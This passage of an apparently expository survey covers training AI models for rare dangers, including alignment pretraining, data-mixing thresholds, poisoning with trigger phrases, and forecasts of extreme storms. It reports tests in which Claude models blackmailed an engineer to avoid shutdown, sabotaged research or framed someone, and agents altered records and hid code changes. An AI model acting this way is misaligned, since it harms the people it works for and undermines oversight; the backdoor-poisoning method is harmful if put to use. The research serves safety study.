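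Tice and colleagues then compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The other two each learned from ordinary text plus one of the two sets of documents, which made up about 1% of the total. All four went through the same post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned choice in the original scenarios and in 1,503 new ones from a textbook, for which nobody had written documents. In the tests after post-training, the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

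| Training text | Original scenarios, before post-training | Original scenarios, after | New scenarios, before | New scenarios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 33.5% | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 27.7% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8% | 20.9% | 40.1% | 14.5% |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 7.1% |

Adding aligned documents worked much better than removing text about AI, and the benefit remained after post-training. Unexpectedly, the model in the third row, which was trained on documents about misaligned AI, ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the 4chan experiment, that a model has to learn about bad behaviour before further training can target it. However, when they added the misaligned documents only during midtraining, or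 only in a short extra stage after it, the model still chose badly 42% to 43% of the time after post-training.

Developers can add the aligned documents late in training. Training on an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half of them from aligned documents, brought the rate after post-training to 9.4%, almost the same as adding ten times as many documents throughout. Training one of these models from scratch cost only about $35,000, so being able to add documents to an existing model matters far more for the largest models. The documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, although Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and couldn't say how much of the drop was due to chance.

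The experiment is seriously weak as evidence about rare dangers because the documents follow the test scenarios closely, and even the new scenarios have the same format and cover similar risks. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and it worked much less well. They suggest this may be because most of the text in a story is about other things, but also because the main documents were more similar to the test. The aligned documents also didn't protect a model from later damage, since all four models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on subtly bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

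### Documents, dialogues and reasons

Most fine-tuning data consists of dialogues between a user and an assistant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared dialogues with documents as training data for making an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, more considerate of animals. They trained one copy on roughly 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, and another on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs. On a test of 26 questions about animal welfare, the copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other scored 40.4%.

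That comparison isn't fair to dialogues. The documents were much longer, and the question-and-answer model learned only from the answers, so the document model trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer model on 0.19 million. The advantage also nearly disappeared with further training on unrelated instruction data. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 samples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000.

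This seems to contradict the lasting effect that Tice and colleagues found. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point to the order of training, since their model had already been trained as an assistant before it was trained on the documents. The two studies differ even more in the amount of data. Tice and colleagues' model was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's.

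Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison. The researchers wrote documents about Claude's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should think and behave, and turned each one into a dialogue in which a user asks a reasonable question and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the dialogues, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers' explanation for the documents' advantage is that models have learned most of what they know from documents, whereas a dialogue full of unfamiliar claims might teach a model that the assistant tends to make things up. Documents therefore look like the better way to teach a model about a hazard, but this doesn't settle which format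 is better for teaching it what to do.

Kutasov and colleagues mainly wanted to correct rare and alarming behaviour. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training data, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and included no cases in which Claude acted on its own using software tools. In these unfamiliar situations, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave.

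To fill the gap, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of cases like the tests, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did nothing wrong. This helped surprisingly little. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour across the three tests for versions of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
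|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasons for the behaviour | about 30 million | 3% |
| More cases with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data was the least like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data that resembled the tests. The quality of the answers was crucial, since the rate was 19% without the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. For an emergency, the equivalent would be answers that explain why a newly lit boiler and headaches in several people point to carbon monoxide, rather than only saying "leave the house".

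Training on cases that resemble the tests could remove the warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place. It lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the tests but didn't improve the model's results in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

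Training on a large set of texts about the constitution, together with stories about AI characters who behave well, also helped here, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. The success of the stories is hard to reconcile with the disappointing results from fiction in Alignment Pretraining. Anthropic's stories explained the characters' reasons and described their inner lives, and its models were more capable, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

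### Choosing examples by what they activate

All these methods leave developers to guess what is missing from their data. *Qwen-Scope* proposes to look inside the model instead, with a sparse autoencoder that splits the activations of one layer of Qwen3-8B into about 65,000 features. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a sample of the existing safety data through the model and record which features it activates at least once.
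2. Have a language model read a short description of each feature and judge whether it matters for safety. The relevant features that never fired are the gaps.
3. Write a direct request for each gap, along with disguised versions of it, and pair each request with a refusal if it is harmful or a helpful answer if it is not.
4. Run the new requests through the model and keep only those that activate the intended feature.

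If $T$ is the set of relevant features, the coverage of a dataset $D$ is the share of them that at least one example activates:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(D) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{f \in T} \mathbf{1}[\text{some example in } D \text{ activates } f]$$

The new examples reached 99.74% coverage, while the same number of randomly generated safety examples left many gaps. However, the fourth step makes high coverage almost inevitable, so the model's behaviour after fine-tuning is a better test. In the table, accuracy is 100 minus the average of the two error rates.

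| Safety examples in fine-tuning | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 random new ones | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 written for gaps | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With 8,000 examples, the method nearly matched the accuracy of 120,000. Its whole improvement over 8,000 existing examples came from fewer needless refusals, and slightly more harmful requests succeeded. Accuracy counts the two errors equally. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the existing examples would be the better choice if a successful attack did more than seven times the harm of a needless refusal. In real use, harmless requests are far more common, so that threshold would be higher. The two-point difference in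 successful attacks may also be due to chance. All the error rates are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 requests of each kind, so two points would be four requests.

Li and colleagues use features to select existing examples instead of writing new ones. They count a feature as safety-related if it fires more often on safety data than on general data. They then build a set of requests by repeatedly adding the one that activates the most new safety features per word. Each feature counts once, however rarely it fires, which makes the method attractive for rare dangers. Dividing by length keeps long requests, which activate more features, from crowding out short ones.

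The finished dataset has only 2,400 examples, half of them selected in this way and half harmless requests from the automated search described earlier. In two models, it gave the best overall balance between safety and helpfulness, ahead of a dataset with 262,000 examples, but it was not the safest. The average rate of unsafe answers was 4.4% with Llama 3.1 and 9.7% with a Qwen model, compared with 2.0% and 2.8% for the full 19,000-example set that its safety half came from. Refusals of harmless requests were lower than with that set, at 28% instead of 49% for Llama and 16% instead of 40% for Qwen. Much of that reduction probably comes from the harmless half of the data, which the 19,000-example set lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing by features.

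Both methods may miss the rarest dangers, because sparse autoencoders tend to omit rare concepts. If the threshold found for Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Qwen, an autoencoder with 65,000 features will usually miss anything much rarer than one token in 65,000. The training data could then cover every feature and still contain no examples of those dangers. Even when a feature exists, it shows only that the model already represents something, so the Qwen team present their method as a way to connect concepts that a model has with behaviour that it lacks. The method might help a model that recognises a gas leak but recommends painkillers, though it can't create a missing feature, such as one that distinguishes two brown mushrooms.

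### Simulated hazards

Developers of self-driving cars can generate dangerous situations in a simulator, which has two advantages over written text. First, it can supply the many combinations of conditions that make rare events so varied. If a hazard differs in ten yes-or-no respects, such as rain, darkness or a child near the kerb, a developer can run each of the 1,024 combinations a hundred times in about 100,000 short drives. Second, the simulator calculates what happens next, including whether the car hits the child, so nobody has to decide whether braking was the right response. By contrast, when developers write a medical emergency for a chatbot, someone has to know the right answer.

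However, a car that trains only on hazards would learn to expect them. If one real drive in a million has a hazard but half of the simulated drives do, the car sees hazards 500,000 times as often in training as it would on the road, and may brake for shadows. Developers can limit this by mixing in normal driving or by giving the simulated hazards less weight. Language models that often refuse requests needlessly after safety training seem to have the same problem.

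A simulator also contains only what its makers have modelled. A simulated mattress on the motorway, for example, behaves realistically only if someone has described how it slides and how other drivers swerve around it. One remedy is to explore widely instead of testing a fixed list of hazards. After making substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, Anthropic explored simulated workplaces for AI agents more broadly and still found new failures, such as agents altering records and hiding a code change.

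### Cases that nobody imagined

The mattress example illustrates the main objection to the targeted-training view, which is that developers can write only the cases they think of. Suppose emergencies come in 1,000 equally common and equally harmful kinds, and a developer thinks of 900. Even perfect training on those 900 leaves a tenth of the harm, and writing more examples of them won't reduce it unless the training carries over to the other 100. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines whether training on documents like those of Tice and colleagues carries over in this way.

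Large numbers of synthetic examples can hide this problem. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's template drew on 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 document types and 7 reasoning styles. That allows 112,000 combinations, but they all express much the same idea. The scenarios in *Alignment Pretraining* came from published writing about AI risk, so they cover the dangers that people in that field had already discussed.

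Finding rare cases depends less on imagination than making them does. Redwood's contractors could try one wording after another until the classifier failed, without knowing beforehand which would work. They still had to recognise an injury, and Ziegler and colleagues state that the whole method assumes someone or something can reliably identify a catastrophe in any new example during training. That assumption is reasonable for injuries in a story, but much less so for an unusual poisoning, which most labellers would mistake for a family cold and a tired dog.

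Using a language model to write the training data doesn't remove the difficulty, because that model may misjudge the same situations as the model being trained. When Kutasov and colleagues filtered responses with the model that Anthropic used to score Claude's answers, the results were even worse than with the first filter. They think this scoring model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. The choice of model matters too. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's study, training on documents written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast using the same template. However, the same Gemini model also graded the test, so it may have given higher scores to answers in its own style.

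### Where fine-tuning has little to build on

Even a case that developers have imagined correctly may be hard to teach if the model learned nothing related to it in pretraining. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied this using 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right code for only 2.8% of the terms.

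The researchers then asked the model for each code 50 times, with some randomness in its answers. If at least one answer was right, they said the model had *latent knowledge* of the term, meaning it had stored something about the code but didn't reliably produce it. They fine-tuned the model on all 800 terms 20 times, using five differently worded questions per term in each pass.

| | Latent knowledge | No latent knowledge |
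|---|---|---|
| Average number of passes before the first correct answer | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Share of terms learned after 20 passes | 98.4% | 69.7% |

That is about 15 exposures for a term with latent knowledge and 57 for a term without it. The model still hadn't learned nearly a third of the second group after 100 exposures. Latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for several measures of the terms' popularity, so popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. But they didn't create latent knowledge experimentally, so some other factor could explain both why the model already partly knew a code and why it learned that code quickly.

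Training the model on some codes did little to improve its answers on others. In a second catalogue, the researchers trained it on 400 terms and tested it on 379 others that it had previously got wrong. It got only 5.8% of these right after at least one of the 20 passes, and even that figure may be too high because a single correct answer was enough to count. Fine-tuning also made the model get some codes wrong that it had previously got right. This was more likely for codes that weren't in the training data, although this result is based on only 43 terms.

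A catalogue code is close to the worst case for generalisation, because nothing about ataxia suggests the number 1251. The lethal dose of an obscure drug is similar. To teach it to a model, a developer has to include that drug in the training data, probably dozens of times in different words, and can't expect examples about 400 other drugs to help much. Fine-tuning on carbon monoxide, by contrast, can build on a lot of common knowledge about boilers, headaches and pets. Before training, developers could sample a model's answers 50 times for each hazard on their list, as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did for codes. Hazards that the model never gets right would need many more examples, or documents at an earlier stage of training.

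## Whether the number of examples or their share of the data matters

A developer who has written a thousand good examples of an emergency still has to decide how much other text to train on with them. If learning depends on the number of examples, the thousand should be as effective in a trillion tokens of training data as in a billion. But if it depends on their share of the data, adding other text makes them less effective. Two studies from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions.

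### Three thousand exposures and almost nothing learned

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) created short biographies of hundreds of thousands of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed the biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture on the mixture. The order and wording of a biography's sentences changed each time it appeared. They counted a fact as known if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right answer.

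A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of its training text. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only when their share rose above 30%. Below the threshold, more training barely helped. When Gu and colleagues extended the run at a 20% share from 32 billion tokens to 512 billion, the model saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero.

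A larger model, with 410 million parameters, had 1.28 million biographies to learn. When biographies made up 40% of the text, it got 80% of the facts right after about 100 exposures to each. When they made up 20%, it got almost none right even after about 200 exposures, because there was more other text between them.

### Packing a knapsack

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity learns the material that reduces its loss most for the capacity it takes up, and doesn't learn the rest, however many times it appears in the data.

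In the theory, a fully trained model has room for $M$ bits of information and uses them to make its average loss as low as possible. Let $r$ be the biographies' share of the text and $p$ the frequency of each fact within them. Storing one bit about a fact saves one bit of loss whenever the fact comes up, which lowers the average loss by $rp$. The loss on web text falls with capacity roughly as $A M^{-\alpha}$, so each further bit spent on web text saves less than the one before. The facts are worth storing only once they offer the better return:

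$$rp \;>\; (1-r)\,\alpha A\, M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

When $r$ is small, $1-r$ is close to one, and a fact's overall frequency $f = rp$ has to exceed

$$f_{\text{thres}} \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The number of exposures doesn't appear in either formula, because the theory describes the end result of sufficiently long training. The threshold is sharp because all the biographical facts are equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at the same point. The model has enough room for them. If a biography takes about 50 bits, 320,000 of them take 16 million, and a model with 70 million parameters can hold about 140 million bits at the two bits per parameter that earlier experiments found. Below the threshold, the model doesn't store the biographies because using the same bits for web text lowers the loss more.

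To test the power law, Gu and colleagues trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different frequencies, and found the lowest frequency at which a model of each size still got 80% of the facts right. This threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152, where the theory predicted 1.283. A model ten times larger can therefore learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. In published Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the popularity a Wikipedia topic needed for a model to know it well also fell roughly as a power of model size, though the exponent varied between families.

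Extrapolating from the smallest model's threshold suggests that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need a few dozen mentions of a fact in its training data to learn it. But this applies the law to a model a thousand times larger. Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model needed two to three times as many exposures as the same calculation predicts, so the real figure could easily be in the hundreds.

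### Fewer facts or shorter ones

The theory suggests two remedies, both of which make each fact more frequent without giving the whole set a larger share of the text. The less intuitive one is to remove some of the facts. When the 410-million-parameter model was trained on all 1.28 million biographies, it learned almost none of them, even at a 30% share of the text, which was already enough to damage its general ability. When Gu and colleagues kept only a quarter of the biographies, the model got 24% of the full set right, and when they kept 56%, it got 40% right. At 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

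The other remedy is to write the facts more briefly. Gu and colleagues took real Wikipedia biographies and added short lines containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these lines amounted to 10% of the original tokens, each fact became about twice as frequent and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact was about three times as frequent and the model learned 20 times as many.

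Discarding facts about dangers means deciding which hazards a model will not learn about, so the choice should depend on their stakes. Short lines would work well for lethal doses but less well for situations, because a line that links headaches to a new boiler doesn't show how a worried person might describe them.

Capacity may also be the wrong explanation. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) attributes the same threshold to the speed of learning. In its account, examples move a model towards a fact and the competing text moves it back. If $\phi$ measures progress from 0 to 1 and $c$ is the concentration of examples in the stream of training text, then progress changes at the rate

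$$\dot{\phi} = c\,G(\phi) - D(\phi)$$

where $G$ is the push from the examples and $D$ the pull from everything else. Below a critical concentration, learning is so slow that no realistic amount of training completes it. The share of examples matters on both accounts, but they point to different remedies. A larger model should help if capacity is the limit, whereas a concentrated burst of examples might be enough if speed is.

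### Two hundred and fifty documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents it takes to teach a model to change its output whenever a particular phrase appears. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 documents but not from 100.

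Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Both models learned the behaviour about equally well and at similar stages of training. Halving or doubling the amount of other text made little difference for the two smaller model sizes. In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues raised the amount of other data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, which also had little effect.

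In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) kept the number of special examples fixed and found that adding similar ordinary ones strengthened a model's learning of a conditional rule. The model still needed a minimum number of special examples, and it learned best when they made up an intermediate share of the data. If this also holds for emergencies, everyday messages about headaches could help a model learn what distinguishes the rare messages that describe an emergency.

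A model can also gradually lose what it learns from a few examples. When Souly and colleagues continued training on ordinary text alone, the triggered behaviour slowly weakened. The speed differed across three cases where the model had learned the behaviour almost perfectly, and they don't claim to know why.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports more complete forgetting. The researchers inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining text, each up to 256 times. A one-billion-parameter model given this material only in the first quarter of training had forgotten it by the end. A model given it only in the last quarter remembered more than one given it throughout. Examples of a danger should therefore continue through training or come late, which is consistent with Tice and colleagues' success in adding documents after midtraining.

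Wei and colleagues also directly tested whether share or number matters. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of text and another on 500 billion, with the same insertions in each. For the same number of copies, the model trained on more text memorized less on nearly all the tests. The effect was gradual, without the abrupt change that Gu and colleagues found, and larger models needed fewer copies than smaller ones.

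### Why both results can hold

Neither Gu and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues compare the shares of the data devoted to each separate thing the model had to learn, so the comparison here is inferred from their figures. In the run with 3,000 exposures, biographies of 320,000 people made up 20% of the text, so each person had about 0.00006%. The 250 documents all taught the same rule, which therefore had 0.00016% of the text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. By this measure, the rule was between 2.6 and 56 times as common as any one biography, and the models learning it were much larger.

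The power law also predicts that the required number of examples will change little with scale if the text grows with the model. A model ten times larger can learn facts 14 times rarer. If it also trains on ten times as much text, the number of exposures at the threshold falls by only about 30%. The capacity theory therefore roughly predicts a "near-constant number" for models that all had 20 tokens per parameter.

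This doesn't explain why the amount of text made so little difference when the model's size stayed the same. Perhaps 250 documents put the rule so far above the threshold that halving its share didn't matter. By the same calculation, 100 documents should have been above the threshold, so they probably failed for another reason. For example, a model may need a minimum number of updates to learn anything new. In that case, an example must recur often enough to be worth storing, or to outpace forgetting, and must also occur enough times in total for the model to finish learning it.

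A simple rule may also reduce loss more for each bit stored. Knowing someone's birth city helps to predict a few tokens per biography, but knowing that a phrase changes everything after it can help with hundreds of tokens in one document. Suppose that a city takes 8 bits to store and saves 8 bits of loss each time it comes up, while a rule takes 500 bits and saves 2,000 each time. The rule is then worth storing even if it comes up only a quarter as often as the city would need to.

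However, a single rule isn't always easy to learn. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold for calculating the slope of a line between two points. With coordinates from 0 to 99, the rule covers about 100 million different questions, and a model has to learn to subtract and divide before it can apply the rule. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

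### What kind of thing manipulation is

Some kinds of manipulation closely resemble a trigger phrase. The planted web instructions that Khodayari and colleagues detected mostly followed stock templates, so a few hundred examples might well be enough to teach a model to notice them.

"This person is being manipulated" is a harder concept because two manipulative conversations may share no distinctive words, and every sentence in them could occur in an honest friendship. One manipulator might flatter a lonely widower for weeks, then invent a debt and ask him not to tell his daughter, while another might use only guilt. If each pattern of manipulation needs its own examples, the concept is more like the set of biographies, though with perhaps dozens of separate items instead of hundreds of thousands. But a model will already have been trained on many examples of flattery, secrecy and requests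 for money in ordinary text. If it only has to learn what they mean in combination, that could take little capacity.

The concept probably falls somewhere between the two, and even a pessimistic estimate of the examples needed may be feasible. With 50 patterns that each need 250 examples, a developer would have to supply 12,500. At the average length of Souly and colleagues' documents, these would make up about 0.008% of the largest model's training text. If the developer wrote only 250 examples in total, each pattern would get five.

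An experiment could separate the effects of number and share by varying each independently. Researchers would train copies of one model on 250, 1,000 or 4,000 manipulative conversations, mixed into 10, 40 or 160 billion tokens of other text. If the number matters, 250 conversations will work equally well in all three amounts of text. If the share matters, 1,000 conversations in 40 billion tokens will work only as well as 250 in 10 billion. The models should then be tested on patterns of manipulation in new wording, and on innocent conversations about money and secrets, so that they can't pass by remembering phrases. Repeating the experiment with one stock phrase and with thousands of unrelated facts would show whether learning about manipulation is more like learning a phrase or learning many separate facts. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for a concept like this.

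### How many exposures a fact takes

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how learning simple facts depends on the number of exposures. They invented facts such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks" and had a language model write hundreds of short texts about each one, including advertisements, news items and forum replies. They inserted these texts at different rates into the training data of models with 360 million parameters, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

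In English, accuracy rose from 34% with no exposures to about 96%. Most of the gain came in the first 300 exposures, and the curve levelled off near 1,000. Merullo and colleagues began to find linear representations in one of their models at about the same number. Part of the levelling-off must be due to the test, since a model that already gets 96% right has little room to improve. Choosing among four answers is also easier than producing the right one unprompted, which Gu and colleagues required. Even so, a model of this size apparently needs hundreds of exposures to learn an isolated fact well, whereas the best learner in Feldman's theorem would need only one or two.

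Training on a fact in one language barely helped models answer questions about it in another. In a model trained half on English and half on Arabic, an exposure in the other language helped about 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. A model trained on a thousand Arabic descriptions of a hazard may therefore answer English questions about it almost as if it had seen none.

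### A cost that the loss hides

How many times a model must see a fact to learn it also depends on the numerical precision used in training. Developers can save computation by training with 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and they mostly judge the result by its *validation loss*, the average loss on text held out from training. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models at both precisions on invented biographies. One dataset contained only biographies, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. In the other, biographies made up 7.2% of the data and the rest was web text.

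| Training data | Extra validation loss with 4-bit training | Exposures needed, compared with 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | about 0.5% | 1.32 times as many |
| Biographies in web text | about 2% | 1.52 times as many |

Part of this disadvantage arises when the 4-bit model answers questions rather than when it learns. When both models used 16-bit arithmetic to answer, the ratios fell to 1.26 and 1.30.

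The loss hides the cost because it counts frequent facts more. Suppose that 4-bit training makes every fact behave as if the model had seen it $2^\delta$ times less often. For a ratio of 1.32, $\delta$ is about 0.4. Let $q(x)$ be the share of facts that occur $2^x$ times and $\ell(x)$ the loss on such a fact. The extra loss on the biographical facts is then

$$\Delta L = \frac{\sum_x q(x)\,2^x\,[\ell(x-\delta)-\ell(x)]}{\sum_x q(x)\,2^x}$$

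The factor $2^x$ is included because facts that are common in training are equally common in the validation text. Common facts therefore dominate the average, but the model has learned them so well that a small delay hardly changes their loss.

Lu and Zhang divided the people into nine equal groups, seen 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. The three rarest groups contained a third of the people but supplied only about 1.4% of the facts in the validation text, while the most common group supplied half. With 4-bit training, the loss rose by between 0.67 and 0.85 on facts seen one to four times, but by at most 0.07 on facts seen 32 times or more. The average increase was 0.32 when every fact counted equally, but only 0.04 when facts were weighted by frequency. Words that appear in every biography, such as "was born in", diluted the average increase further. When the biographies were mixed with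 web text, the validation set contained none of them, so it couldn't measure the missing facts.

Some of the extra exposures are needed because of rounding errors in the gradients. Lu and Zhang reproduced this effect by adding random noise to the gradients of 16-bit training, much as differentially private training does. They trained with Adam, which takes smaller steps when noise makes the gradients larger. In their simplified model, a fact needs $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) times as many exposures when the noise is as large as the ordinary variation between batches. Raising the learning rate to make up for the smaller steps didn't eliminate the need for extra exposures. In a test with stronger noise, about two thirds of the extra exposures were needed because noise obscured the signal in each update, which larger steps can't fix.

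Learning of rare facts improved less than the loss did. When the models trained only on biographies used an adapted version of NVIDIA's published 4-bit method, the gap in loss shrank by 60%, but the number of extra exposures needed shrank by only 42% (on a logarithmic scale). Lu and Zhang suggest showing fact-rich data more often to compensate, though they haven't tested how that would affect a model's other abilities. Training faster on more text helps only if the additional text repeats the same facts.

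At a ratio of 1.52, a 4-bit model would learn about as much from 40 mentions of a dangerous drug interaction as a 16-bit model would from 26. The ratio could be smaller or larger in a commercial model, because the largest model tested had only 97 million parameters and the experiments simulated 4-bit arithmetic instead of running it on chips designed for it.

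## Whether training carries over to rare cases never shown

No developer can put every kind of emergency into a training set, so a model will sometimes face one that none of its examples covered. How well it handles it depends on what it learned from other cases. This is hard to test in language models, because few dangers are entirely absent from their training text. The best evidence comes instead from weather forecasts, gambles for money and an invented set of rules.

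AI weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather. They predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next one, much as a language model generates text one token at a time. Most contain no physics equations. Researchers can therefore remove every violent storm from the data, train a new model on the rest, and test how well it forecasts a violent storm.

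### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons, for example) from training data for FourCastNet, one of the first AI weather models. Tropical cyclones are rated from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at the centre. The researchers deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed a quarter of the data and roughly every storm of Category 3 or above. They trained five models on each of five training sets and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

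| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter missing, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| No storms of Category 3 or above | Much too weak, with pressure barely below 980 |
| No such storms in one ocean basin | In that basin, many storms well below 970 |

When the models trained without strong storms started from a storm that was still weak, they predicted its growth reasonably well for about a day. The predicted growth then slowed sharply near 988 hectopascals, the edge of their training data. When they started from a storm already stronger than that, they predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023, but every forecast from these models had it weakening at first and staying above 980 hectopascals for five days. Anyone relying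 on these forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm, with no sign in the output that the forecasts were wrong.

The problem didn't show up in the usual scores either. These models did about as well as those trained on all the data on global weather, tropical weather and weaker storms. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, probably because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare.

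The models' training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressure below 988 hPa, but these didn't help with tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues think this is because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone runs on heat from condensing water, and its winds rise steeply as its pressure falls. In storms at higher latitudes, very low pressure often goes with light winds.

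Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong storms in the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic correctly predicted that every tested storm there would intensify. In 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on all the storms. They did worse on the others, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from overall, since about half of the deleted storms came from the Western Pacific.

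The models' failure is better explained by the missing examples than by a failure to learn the physics. Sun and colleagues found that even the models trained on the full dataset broke a basic balance between wind and pressure near the centre of a storm, yet those models still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. Reweighting can't fix the problem, because there are no examples to give more weight to. Sun and colleagues suggest simulating strong storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training data, as supporters of targeted training would.

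The experiment covers one model and one hazard. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same limit because they learn in much the same way, but haven't tested this. Repeating the experiment would take a lot of compute, since the 25 models took about 700 GPU-days to train.

### Breaking a local record

Researchers who can't retrain a model can instead test it on weather more extreme than any in its training period. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the leading physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A record meant that a point on the map was hotter, colder or windier than it had been in that calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The year 2020 had about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records.

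The AI models mostly did better than HRES over the whole year's weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even a perfect forecast of this type would show such a pattern. A model that minimises its squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. To see what follows, suppose that a day's temperature differs from normal by $x = f + e$, where $f$ is the part that can be forecast and $e$ is chance. If both are normally distributed and $f$ accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance, then

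$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid x] = \rho x$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8, the average forecast is 4 degrees above normal for days that turn out 5 degrees above normal, and 8 degrees above for days that turn out 10 degrees above. The shortfall doubles from one degree to two even though the forecaster has made no mistake. It arises because the evaluator selected days that became extreme, which are days when chance raised the temperature.

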